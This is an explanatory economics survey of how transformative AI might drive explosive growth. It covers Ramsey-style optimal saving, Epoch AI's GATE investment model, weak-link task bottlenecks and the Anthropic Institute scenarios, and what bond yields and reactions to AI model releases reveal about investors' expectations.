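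Suppose A starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.1% for each 1% increase in capital. With a saving rate of 23% and depreciation of 5%, output initially grows at about 2.1% a year and becomes infinite after 258 years. With a saving rate of 55%, this takes 72 years. If A instead rises by 0.5% for each 1% increase in capital, it takes 52 years at the lower saving rate and 14 at the higher one. Saving therefore still matters in this economy, but it determines when the explosion happens rather than the rate of steady growth.

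William Nordhaus earlier derived a singularity by assuming that machines become more productive at a constant rate and that capital can easily replace labour. Farboodi and colleagues need neither assumption because, in their model, automation spreads to new tasks as data accumulates and eventually makes labour unimportant. They also treat all tasks alike, so no single task holds back the rest for long. Jones and Tonetti describe an economy in which the least improved tasks, its "weak links", limit total output, which could delay or prevent an explosion.

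Output cannot become infinite, because something the model leaves out, such as energy, materials or the time it takes to build a factory, would become scarce first. The model's date for infinite output is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until some such limit took effect.

### Choosing a best path when output explodes

A planner in this economy has to compare futures in which consumption is unlimited after a certain date. Farboodi and colleagues call a household's path optimal if its total discounted utility is infinite or if it satisfies both the Ramsey formula and the transversality condition.

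The first case does little to narrow the choice between paths. With θ = 1, utility has no ceiling, so any path that reaches unlimited consumption and keeps it has infinite total utility. In the example above, one economy reaches it after 72 years and another after 258. This definition gives a planner no reason to prefer the earlier date, even though it would make people far better off for nearly two centuries. For any θ below 1, the condition for an optimum in an AK economy also eventually fails, because the return on capital rises too high for a fixed ρ to offset.

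With θ above 1, total utility stays finite even when consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. At θ = 2, for example, utility is −1/c, which rises to zero when consumption becomes infinite and stays there. Ramsey called this maximum level of utility bliss. Plans differ only in how far utility falls short of bliss before the economy reaches it. Each plan's total shortfall is finite, so a planner can compare the plans.

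Under Ramsey's 1928 rule, a planner with constant curvature and no discounting saves 1/θ of output after depreciation, whatever the interest rate. When the return on capital becomes very large, a ρ of 2% and depreciation of 5% hardly matter, so the planner's saving rate approaches 50% at θ = 2. Households in a market save less because they ignore the data that their investment provides to others. If A rises by 0.1% for each 1% increase in capital, their saving rate approaches 45%.

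The second case in the definition still needs adjusting, because the transversality condition concerns the value of capital as time goes to infinity, and here capital becomes infinite at a finite date. The natural replacement is to require that the value of capital shrink to zero as that date approaches. This holds when θ = 2 and people save half their output, because marginal utility is then inversely proportional to the square of consumption and its fall more than offsets the increase in capital.

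### Who will buy the output?

When saving is high, consumers buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that this could hold back AI itself. As investment takes up more of output, the consumer market shrinks and innovation may earn too little to continue. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, published the paper and describes the mechanism in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. Firms that foresee a smaller market may decide that automating the next task is not worth the cost, and productivity then stalls even though the technology could go further. The underlying model has two types of households, which spend different fractions of any additional income.

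The standard Ramsey model leaves out this problem because it takes technology as given. Firms do not have to recover the cost of inventing anything, and people invest whatever they do not consume. The question is therefore how much smaller the consumer market would be for an innovator deciding whether to develop a new machine.

In the AK economy with A = 0.30, how much an innovator loses when people save more depends on how long the innovator can profit. If output is 100, the capital stock is 333. All future consumption, discounted at the 25% return on machines, is also worth 333, whether people save 23% or 55%. Saving more postpones consumer spending but does not lower its present value, because later spending rises enough to offset the delay. An innovator who could earn a fixed share of consumer spending forever would therefore lose nothing from higher saving.

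Competitors usually catch up sooner. If the innovator can profit for only ten years, the consumer market during that time is worth 18% less when people save 55% than when they save 23%, which is a modest loss. But with θ = 1 and a saving rate of 93%, the market is worth 80% less, and the BIS argument becomes much stronger. A higher saving rate also enlarges the market for investment goods. When saving rises from 23% to 55%, spending on machines more than doubles, so innovations that make machines cheaper to build become more profitable. The BIS argument therefore applies mainly to innovations in consumer goods and services.

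In a more drastic version of the argument, the economy shrinks. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where machines have replaced every worker. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, and the workers have no money, so total demand is 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000. This result requires the owners to have reached bliss in Ramsey's sense, where consuming more would add nothing to their enjoyment. Under the standard utility function, people always want more, so the owners would keep consuming and investing.

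A milder shortage of demand can arise without such an extreme assumption. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. This tends to push interest rates down, whereas they rise sharply in Fernández-Villaverde's model. Fornaro and Wolf find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by making borrowing cheaper, although in the short run it faces a harder choice between inflation and employment.

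## Epoch AI's GATE model of AI investment and growth

*GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI, describes how investment might create machines that can do all the work, whereas a simple AK economy starts with them. GATE is short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its planner faces the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans problem, but can invest in computer chips and AI research as well as in ordinary capital.

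With Epoch's default settings, the best plan devotes about a quarter of world output to AI in 2025, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Actual AI spending has been far lower, and Epoch does not present these figures as forecasts. Economists have argued most about the growth rates, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do might hold back the rest of the economy.

### From investment to digital workers

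GATE's planner adds up discounted utility as in a Cass–Koopmans economy with a growing population. The default settings are ρ = 5%, θ = 1.45 and population growth of 0.25% a year, and world output starts at $110 trillion. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research.

Epoch measures the raw computing power of chips in floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a chip performs. In 2025 a dollar bought hardware capable of about 10¹⁸ operations a year. Hardware research raises this number only for new chips, while software research gets more out of every chip, including old ones. Raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute".

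Hardware efficiency H improves at the rate

(dH/dt)/H = constant × R^λ / H^φ,

where R is spending on hardware research. Software follows an equation of the same form. With λ = 0.14 for both, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. Progress also gets harder as it goes on, since φ is 0.08 for hardware and 0.32 for software. At constant spending, each doubling of efficiency slows further improvement by about 5% and 20% respectively.

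The starting rates are high, however, at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. About 30% of the stock of chips fails or becomes obsolete each year. Better software would more than offset this loss, raising effective compute by about 40% in the first year even if nobody bought a chip.

The planner uses some of the compute to train AI models and the rest to run them. Training happens once and makes AI capable of more tasks. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. By default, using 100 times as much compute to run a model on a task has the same effect as 10 times as much training. Once training compute passes a threshold, every tenfold increase adds the same number of tasks until AI can do them all. If full automation took 100,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase would automate a fifth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the threshold.

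The compute that runs AI models supplies "digital workers". Epoch calculates the number of digital workers on each task by dividing the compute that the planner assigns to it by the compute needed to match one human worker. Matching one worker takes between 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest tasks, such as recognising printed characters, and 10²⁴ for the hardest. At 2025 prices and software efficiency, the hardware for one digital worker cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest tasks and $1 million for the hardest.

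### How the tasks combine

Human and digital workers produce output together with capital:

**Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ.**

K is ordinary capital, F is land and other natural resources in fixed supply, and A is general technology, which stays constant. T is the total work that people and AI do. The default values are α = 0.35 and μ = 0, so natural resources do not limit growth unless a user changes the setting.

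T combines a whole range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

T = [∫ Tᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here Tᵢ is the number of human workers on task i, plus the number of digital workers if AI can do the task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and no amount of some tasks can make up for a lack of the others. A restaurant with a hundred waiters and one cook still serves only what the cook can prepare. Epoch sets σ at about 0.61, based on estimates between 0.45 and 0.87.

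Suppose that AI takes over a share f of all tasks and does unlimited amounts of them, that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and that ordinary capital keeps pace with output. Output can then rise to at most

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

times its original level. The table gives this ceiling, along with two less favourable cases. In one, displaced workers stop working. In the other, σ is 0.17, the strongest complementarity that GATE's users can choose.

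| Share of tasks AI does | Workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working | Workers move, σ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times | 16 times |

An economy can therefore grow fast, at least for a while, even if its tasks are complementary. At 20% a year, output reaches 2.5 times its original level in five years. If AI still did only 30% of tasks at that point, growth would have to slow.

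### Adjustment costs and the approach to an AK economy

Factories and power supplies take time to build, so expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly. Suppose the existing stock of chips would cost V at ordinary prices, and the planner wants to add a fraction x to it within a year. The cost is

**V [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χa),**

with a = 2 years and χ = 4. Adding 10% to the stock costs 13% of V, and adding 50% costs 188% of V. Doubling the stock within a year costs ten times V. Epoch chose these steep costs because a chip factory takes roughly two years to build and depends on specialised equipment. Ordinary capital follows the same equation with a = 1 and χ = 2, so doubling it costs only 1.5 times its value.

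As AI learns more tasks, the economy becomes more like an AK economy, because people can build more digital workers by buying chips. Once AI can do every task, doubling both compute and ordinary capital doubles T and K, and if μ = 0, output doubles too.

While chips and software are still improving, digital workers keep getting cheaper, so growth is faster than in a plain AK economy. Growth levels off as these improvements near their physical limits. In the very long run, waste heat limits usable compute to 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, about twenty billion times what was available to run AI in 2025, and labour would become scarce again.

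Because A is constant in GATE, AI does not speed up research outside computing. Epoch left this effect out partly because it could make consumption infinite, which the planner's problem cannot easily handle. The omission lowers the model's growth rates.

### Results and actual spending

Under GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Growth passes 30%, a common threshold for explosive growth, only when AI can do about 50–70% of tasks. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives a range for growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%.

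The best plan invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The optimum is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do their work. If that were worth $50 trillion a year, a $25 trillion investment would pay off by bringing full automation forward six months. The planner also considers how much richer people will be by then. If their consumption has doubled, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much at θ = 1.45, so the investment would have to bring automation forward about 16 months.

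Actual spending has grown quickly but is far below this level. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly twice that for 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a projection of $658 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026. That is about 0.6% of world output and 1/38 of GATE's optimum for 2025, even though it includes non-AI spending. According to the BIS, the industry expects global AI-related investment to reach $3–4 trillion by 2030, which would be less than 4% of world output in 2025.

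Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Others think it invests too much. Fortune also reports that the strategist Joachim Klement calls the AI boom a bubble and says it is already 60% larger than the dot-com bubble was at its peak. Wachter and Wachter warn that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. Both views could be right, because a planner counts the gains to everyone, while a firm has to repay its lenders from its own revenue.

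### Research spillovers and doubts about automation

Epoch built two optional additions to make investment more realistic. The first deals with research whose benefits go partly to competitors. The planner divides research spending by a number ξ when predicting its effects, and so underestimates what research will achieve. If ξ is 10, the planner expects $10 billion of research to do only as much as $1 billion would. The planner sticks to its plan even when progress is faster than expected.

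Potlogea and Ho found that setting ξ to 10 barely changed AI investment in the first year. GATE's equations help explain why. With λ = 0.14, cutting research spending to a tenth slows progress by only 28%, so the planner's mistake has less effect than a factor of 10 suggests. The planner also still counts the full benefit of buying chips, whereas a firm that cannot capture most of the value its AI creates would have less reason to buy chips as well as to fund research.

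The second addition makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance that it will eventually do them all. The planner can't tell which is true until AI reaches 30%, so it has to invest before knowing. Together, the additions reduce first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. Most of the reduction must come from uncertainty, since the spillovers alone made little difference.

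In GATE, however, full automation always turns out to be possible. The uncertainty setting therefore shows how unfounded doubts delay investment, but not what would happen if an economy invested $16 trillion a year and then found that automation could not go beyond 30%.

The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, questions whether AI firms do too little research. Firms do not bear all of the harm that AI might cause, such as biological attacks or political instability, and those racing for a monopoly may overinvest at first. Golub recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model to study such distortions.

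### Can a planner's optimum serve as a forecast?

In the documentation, Epoch AI says that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are separate from Epoch's own expectations. It considers the model most useful for understanding broad patterns. Potlogea and Ho think growth is extremely unlikely to reach 23% in 2027. The announcement calls the immediate jump in AI investment unrealistic and attributes such results partly to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment.

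The results may also contain numerical errors. A computer searches for the best plan by adjusting 800 numbers, five choices for each of 160 years, until it can no longer improve the total, and it may stop at a plan that is not the best. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly and checking whether the results change a lot.

Golub thinks a planner is a reasonable starting point and notes that, apart from research spillovers, sufficiently complete markets would reach the same outcome. Potlogea and Ho suggest that real investors may spend less because they fear future regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or because they follow convention. They say they cannot tell which explanation matters most.

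GATE's 5% discount rate makes the gap look smaller than it should. Epoch bases it on the 3–7% rates that developed countries use to discount consumption, which correspond to r in the Ramsey formula, but the model uses it to discount utility, which makes it ρ. With consumption growth of 2% and θ = 1.45, the planner therefore discounts consumption at 7.9%. To discount it at 5%, ρ would have to be about 2.1%, and a planner that patient would probably invest even more in AI.

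The $25 trillion is best read as an estimate of what investment would be worth if compute automated work on GATE's schedule and somebody could act on behalf of everyone who benefits. It is weak evidence that investors are making a mistake, because they may have good reasons to doubt the schedule. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.75% in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't refute the model, because nobody had made the investment that produces fast growth in GATE.

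### Weak links

The argument that a few remaining tasks could hold back an automated economy goes back to Aghion and colleagues. They began with a model by Joseph Zeira, in which automation raises both growth and capital's share of income. If no new tasks are automated, output per worker grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, where g is the growth rate of general technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. With g = 1%, raising α from a third to a half would raise growth from 1.5% to 2%. But growth had not risen steadily over two centuries of automation, and capital's share had been roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

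Aghion and colleagues resolved this using the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving services take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". When tasks are complementary, nearly all of them can be automated without speeding up growth or giving all income to capital. The same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

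Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 0.5 and software becomes free and unlimited, GDP rises by only about 2%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. On this view, large gains come only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued in November, uses history to estimate how long that might take. In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that took place by 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines.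 Improving the machines at already automated tasks contributed much less.

They then project this process forward, with AI helping to automate both production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy changes as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

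The historical evidence is less solid than these results may suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They also lowered their estimate of how much faster machines' productivity at individual tasks grew than workers', from at least five percentage points a year in their January draft to at least three in March.

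The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that even Jones's fastest case, with 13% growth in 2040, starts automation too late. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then. The two disagree about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, and past automation can settle that only if AI resembles it.

Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They were responding to forecasts common among people who work in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to prepare for the economy to double in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year.

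### The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, also treat tasks as complements, with σ = 0.5. In their extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on each. Nine tenths of this use replaces workers, and no new tasks appear for them. Growth reaches 15.4% a year and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged. They don't estimate how likely this scenario is.

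Their model has no planner and no households that decide how much to save. Instead, people supply more capital when it earns more. By default, a 1% rise in capital's rental price increases its supply by 3%. Korinek and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the size of this response. In the table, all changes are relative to an economy without AI in 2030.

| Additional capital when its rental price rises by 1% | GDP | Average wage | Return after depreciation |
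|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 10.3% |
| 3% (default) | +32% | +10% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 6.5% |

As in Korinek and Suh's model of the transition, whether the average worker gains or loses depends on how much capital people provide.

The default case may be too optimistic for an economy growing this fast. Korinek and colleagues note that linking the return on capital to growth through an Euler equation could raise the return substantially. In their default case, the return rises by only 1.8 percentage points. If consumption growth rose with GDP growth from 2% to 15.4%, the Ramsey formula with θ = 1.45 would raise it by about 19 points. The increase could be smaller, because consumption could grow more slowly than GDP while people build up capital, and growth this fast occurs only at the end of the scenario. But a higher return would move the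 results towards the first row of the table, with lower GDP and lower wages.

### Epoch's reply

Potlogea and Ho answered the bottleneck argument in June 2025, before these papers appeared. They had expected complementarity between tasks to slow growth more than it did. Growth usually still accelerated sharply, even when they made complementarity much stronger than the default. They then combined three restrictions, which were research spillovers, uncertainty, and the assumption that workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and passed 30% around full automation.

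They accept that GATE leaves out other obstacles, such as the slow spread of new technology and the need for robots. But it also leaves out forces that would speed up growth, including AI's contribution to research in other fields. They worry that adding one obstacle after another would amount to forcing the model to give a familiar answer. They reject both a probability below 1% and one above 99% that growth above 30% is possible this century.

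The reply is convincing against the claim that complementary tasks rule out fast growth. GATE and the Anthropic Institute's model also give fairly similar results. At about 30% automation, growth exceeds 20% in GATE and reaches 15% in the Institute's model. The match is only rough, because Epoch counts the tasks AI can do, while Korinek and colleagues count those it actually performs.

The reply is weaker on how soon automation will happen. GATE assumes that enough compute can automate any task, so it cannot test whether some essential tasks will remain out of reach. In one path in their January draft, Jones and Tonetti assume that people always perform a small set of tasks, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve. Even then, a long boom would be possible. If people kept a tenth of all tasks and σ were only 0.17, output could rise sixteenfold, which takes about 15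 years at 20% growth.

The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will take over real work, and current growth figures provide little evidence about that. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so the slow growth of 2026 fits the extreme scenario about as well as the modest one.

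## Interest rates as a test of whether markets expect transformative AI

Interest rates, unlike growth figures, depend partly on what people expect. Nordhaus used market returns to choose a discount rate for climate policy. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the Ramsey formula in reverse, inferring from interest rates what investors expect from AI. They argued that long-term rates would be far higher if investors thought transformative AI was close, whether they expected it to make people rich or to kill them. Rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

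The argument concerns real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). The yield on such a bond is the yearly return, after inflation, to someone who buys it today and holds it to maturity, so it measures the real rate fairly directly.

### Adding extinction to the Ramsey formula

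Suppose humanity survives the next year with probability 1 − h. The proceeds of saving are worth something only if somebody is there to consume them, so the condition behind the Ramsey formula is now

c^(−θ) = (1 − h)(1 + r) [c(1 + g)]^(−θ) / (1 + ρ).

For small rates this becomes

**r = ρ + h + θg.**

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) includes the hazard rate h in ρ, but it helps to keep the two separate. People who expect to be much richer want to enjoy some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. In both cases less money is available to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher return.

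With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extinction hazard rate of 28% a year, with growth still at 2%, also gives 31%, although humanity would then have only a 6% chance of surviving the next ten years. We could therefore infer from an interest rate of 31% that investors expected something extreme, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad. Even a hazard rate of 1% a year, which amounts to a 26% chance of extinction within thirty years, adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

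The risk of a catastrophe that people would survive has the opposite effect. If a war might leave everyone alive but poor, savings become more valuable, which lowers the interest rate.

Nobody has measured how the risk of extinction has changed over time, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't measure how much interest rates would change across a whole economy. The effect of extinction risk could well be stronger, because someone who expects only their own death may still save for their children.

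Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. With ρ = 2% and θ = 2, that is 25 times the dividend when growth is 2%, but only about 8 times when growth is 10%. So news of faster growth could lower share prices. Public shareholders might also receive none of the profits from transformative AI, because the company that builds it might be privately owned or a government might take its profits.

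### Growth expectations and real rates

The test works only if real rates rise when people expect faster growth. To check this, Chow and colleagues used surveys covering 89 countries, in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also adjusted for the risk of government default.

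They then compared changes in expected growth with changes in real rates, over periods ranging from the gap between two surveys to five years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average, with individual estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. Real rates also tended to be higher before decades of fast growth than before decades of slow growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, although the decades overlap and the four economies tend to move together.

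If the half-point response held for much larger changes, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points. That is half the increase in the earlier example, but it would still be obvious. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover only very small changes. To remove outliers, the researchers dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between two surveys. Changes in expected growth also never explained more than a tenth of the changes in real rates, and a test of causation based on patents was unfinished in the November 2023 draft.

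At the end of 2022, real yields on ten-year and thirty-year US bonds were both 1.6%. Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. Chow and colleagues found no real rates above 5% in their data. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

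Real yields have risen since then. The asset manager State Street puts the ten-year TIPS yield at about 1.9% in April 2026, up from a low of −1.1% in mid-2021. By 20 October 2026, the ten-year real yield had reached 2.77%.

The increase since the end of 2022 is nearly 1.2 percentage points. If higher growth expectations explained all of it, investors would now expect growth over the next decade to be about 1.2 points faster at θ = 1, or 2.2 points faster if real rates respond by only half a point for each extra point of growth. Either would be a big change for a rich country but far short of explosive growth. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

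### What if investors are unsure?

So far the examples have assumed that investors know what will happen. Uncertainty makes the test much weaker.

At a yield of 3%, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs $41 today. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that another $100 will be practically worthless to them by then, because they will be either dead or extremely rich. If nothing changes in the other 80% of cases, they will pay 20% less for the bond, or about $33, and its yield will rise to 3.7%.

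A formula for bond yields by Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, covers this case. If p is the probability that additional consumption will be worthless in T years, and y₀ is the yield without that possibility, the yield with continuous compounding is

**y = y₀ − ln(1 − p)/T.**

| Chance that extra consumption is worthless when the bond matures | Increase in 10-year yield | Increase in 30-year yield |
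|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If everyone were certain that growth would be 2% for ten years and 30% for the following twenty, the thirty-year yield would be 21.7% at ρ = 1% and θ = 1, or 18.7 points above normal. A 20% chance of the same future raises the yield by only 0.7 points, much less than a fifth of that increase (3.7 points), because the bond keeps its full value in the other 80% of futures, and those determine most of its price. Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates works the same way.

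The strength of the test therefore depends on how likely investors think transformative AI is. A 50% chance that money will be worthless in ten years would add 6.9 points to the ten-year yield. With the yield at 2.77%, the rate without AI would have to be about −4.2%, far below the low of 2021. That is hard to believe, so in this model investors as a group do not assign a probability near 50%. With a 20% chance, the rate without AI would have to be 0.5%, which is low but not absurd.

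The thirty-year yield is less informative because a 20% chance adds only 0.7 points to it, and economists do not know the normal level of real rates that precisely. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) use bond prices and four models to estimate the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Their four estimates differ by about a percentage point.

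The table also describes AI's effects on growth rather than its arrival. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that AI will raise growth from 2% to 30% starting in eight years. A ten-year bond would mature after only two years of that faster growth. If growth did speed up, then at θ = 1 an extra dollar at maturity would still be worth 57% of what it would be worth without AI. The ten-year yield would rise by 2.4 points, about a third of the figure in the table. Investors could therefore expect a breakthrough late in the decade without ten-year yields being very high.

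Uncertainty about growth also has an effect of its own. If consumption growth varies around its average g with variance v, and its logarithm is normally distributed, the formula used by Chow and colleagues becomes, in the notation used here,

r = ρ + h + θg − ½θ²v.

The last term is negative because people save as a precaution against bad years. With θ = 2 and a standard deviation of 2%, it lowers the interest rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 10%, it lowers the rate by two percentage points, which cancels the effect of one extra percentage point of expected growth. If AI raises expected growth but also makes growth much less predictable, the real rate may hardly change.

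### Can traders profit from being right?

A trader who expects AI to make money worthless has no obvious way to gain from that belief, because a bet that pays off only after extinction, or only once everyone is rich, is not worth making. The sensible response is to spend more now, but one person's spending does not move the interest rate.

However, the bet can pay off before transformative AI arrives. If the yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26%. A trader who has sold such bonds short, meaning borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, profits from that fall as soon as other investors change their minds. Chow and colleagues estimated that if the market was wrong, investors were forgoing at least $1 trillion in profit on American government bonds alone.

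The trade is still risky. If the yield first falls by one point, the price rises by 35%, and a trader who has borrowed heavily may have to close the position before being proved right. The trade also makes money only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful, and in the case of extinction they might never do so in time.

There may also be too few such traders. In a simple market with logarithmic utility, prices reflect investors' average belief, weighted by wealth. If people with 5% of all wealth were certain that money would be worthless in thirty years, and nobody else had considered the possibility, the thirty-year yield would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. They would also spend their wealth faster than others, so their influence would shrink. Yields could therefore stay low even if a well-informed minority expected transformative AI soon.

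This objection weakens the 2023 argument less than it might seem, because that argument allows for the possibility that the market is wrong. But it matters a great deal for forecasting AI from bond yields. Yields are useful for that only if investors have good reasons for not expecting transformative AI, and if most of them have never thought about the question, their opinion contains little information.

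### Growth is not one thing

A second objection concerns the value of money in a rich future. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts the reasoning about consumption but objects that "economic growth" can mean either more of what people already buy or things that nobody could buy before.

The difference matters because the interest rate depends on marginal utility, which falls if people only get more of the same goods. But suppose people in a rich future can buy an expensive medical treatment that adds twenty healthy years to their lives. They may want additional money as much as people do now, and they have good reason to save for the treatment. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing Philip Trammell's work showing that new goods can keep marginal utility high even if consumption grows without limit.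 In that case, real interest rates need not rise.

The same happens if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. If everyone becomes ten times richer together, they don't feel richer, so they have no reason to save less.

Both cases are extremes. Most people would probably value an additional dollar somewhat less if they were ten times richer, even with new things to buy, so rapid growth should still raise rates, but by less than the formula implies. Neither case affects the argument about extinction, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, whatever new products might be invented. Low long-term yields are therefore stronger evidence against investors expecting extinction than against their expecting abundance.

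### How bond yields react to new AI models

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi tested the theory another way, by looking at how yields change when AI news arrives. The level of interest rates depends on many things, but if AI news matters, yields should move around the days it comes out. Andrews and Farboodi followed American government bond yields from fifteen trading days before to fifteen days after each major model release by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

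Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the decline had not reversed by the end of the period. It began before the releases, perhaps because some outside experts had early access to the models.

In the simplest version of their model, this means the average release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which Andrews and Farboodi call either "doom" or "bliss". Both outcomes make additional consumption worthless, so we cannot tell from safe bond yields which one investors consider less likely. The average decline corresponds to a fall of 0.13 percentage points in the yearly probability of doom or bliss or, at θ = 2, a fall of 0.07 percentage points in expected yearly growth.

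In July 2026 they published a revised version under a new title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. It covers 30 release dates from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025, and groups them by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median predicted date became earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to show faster progress, and did not rise around the other 13.

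This makes the simple interpretation hard to accept. It would mean that when investors learn AI is progressing faster than expected, they predict slower growth or think an extreme outcome less likely. The implied changes are also very large, adding up over 30 releases to a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in expected yearly growth. Investors who had expected 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

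The declines could be partly due to chance, since much other news affected bonds in those years. To test this, the study compared the actual release dates with thousands of sets of random dates. Over a window of fifteen trading days on either side of a release, the probability of a result this extreme arising by chance was about 4%, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With a window twice as long, it was 13%. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases with good news, for which the probabilities were 0.7% and 4%.

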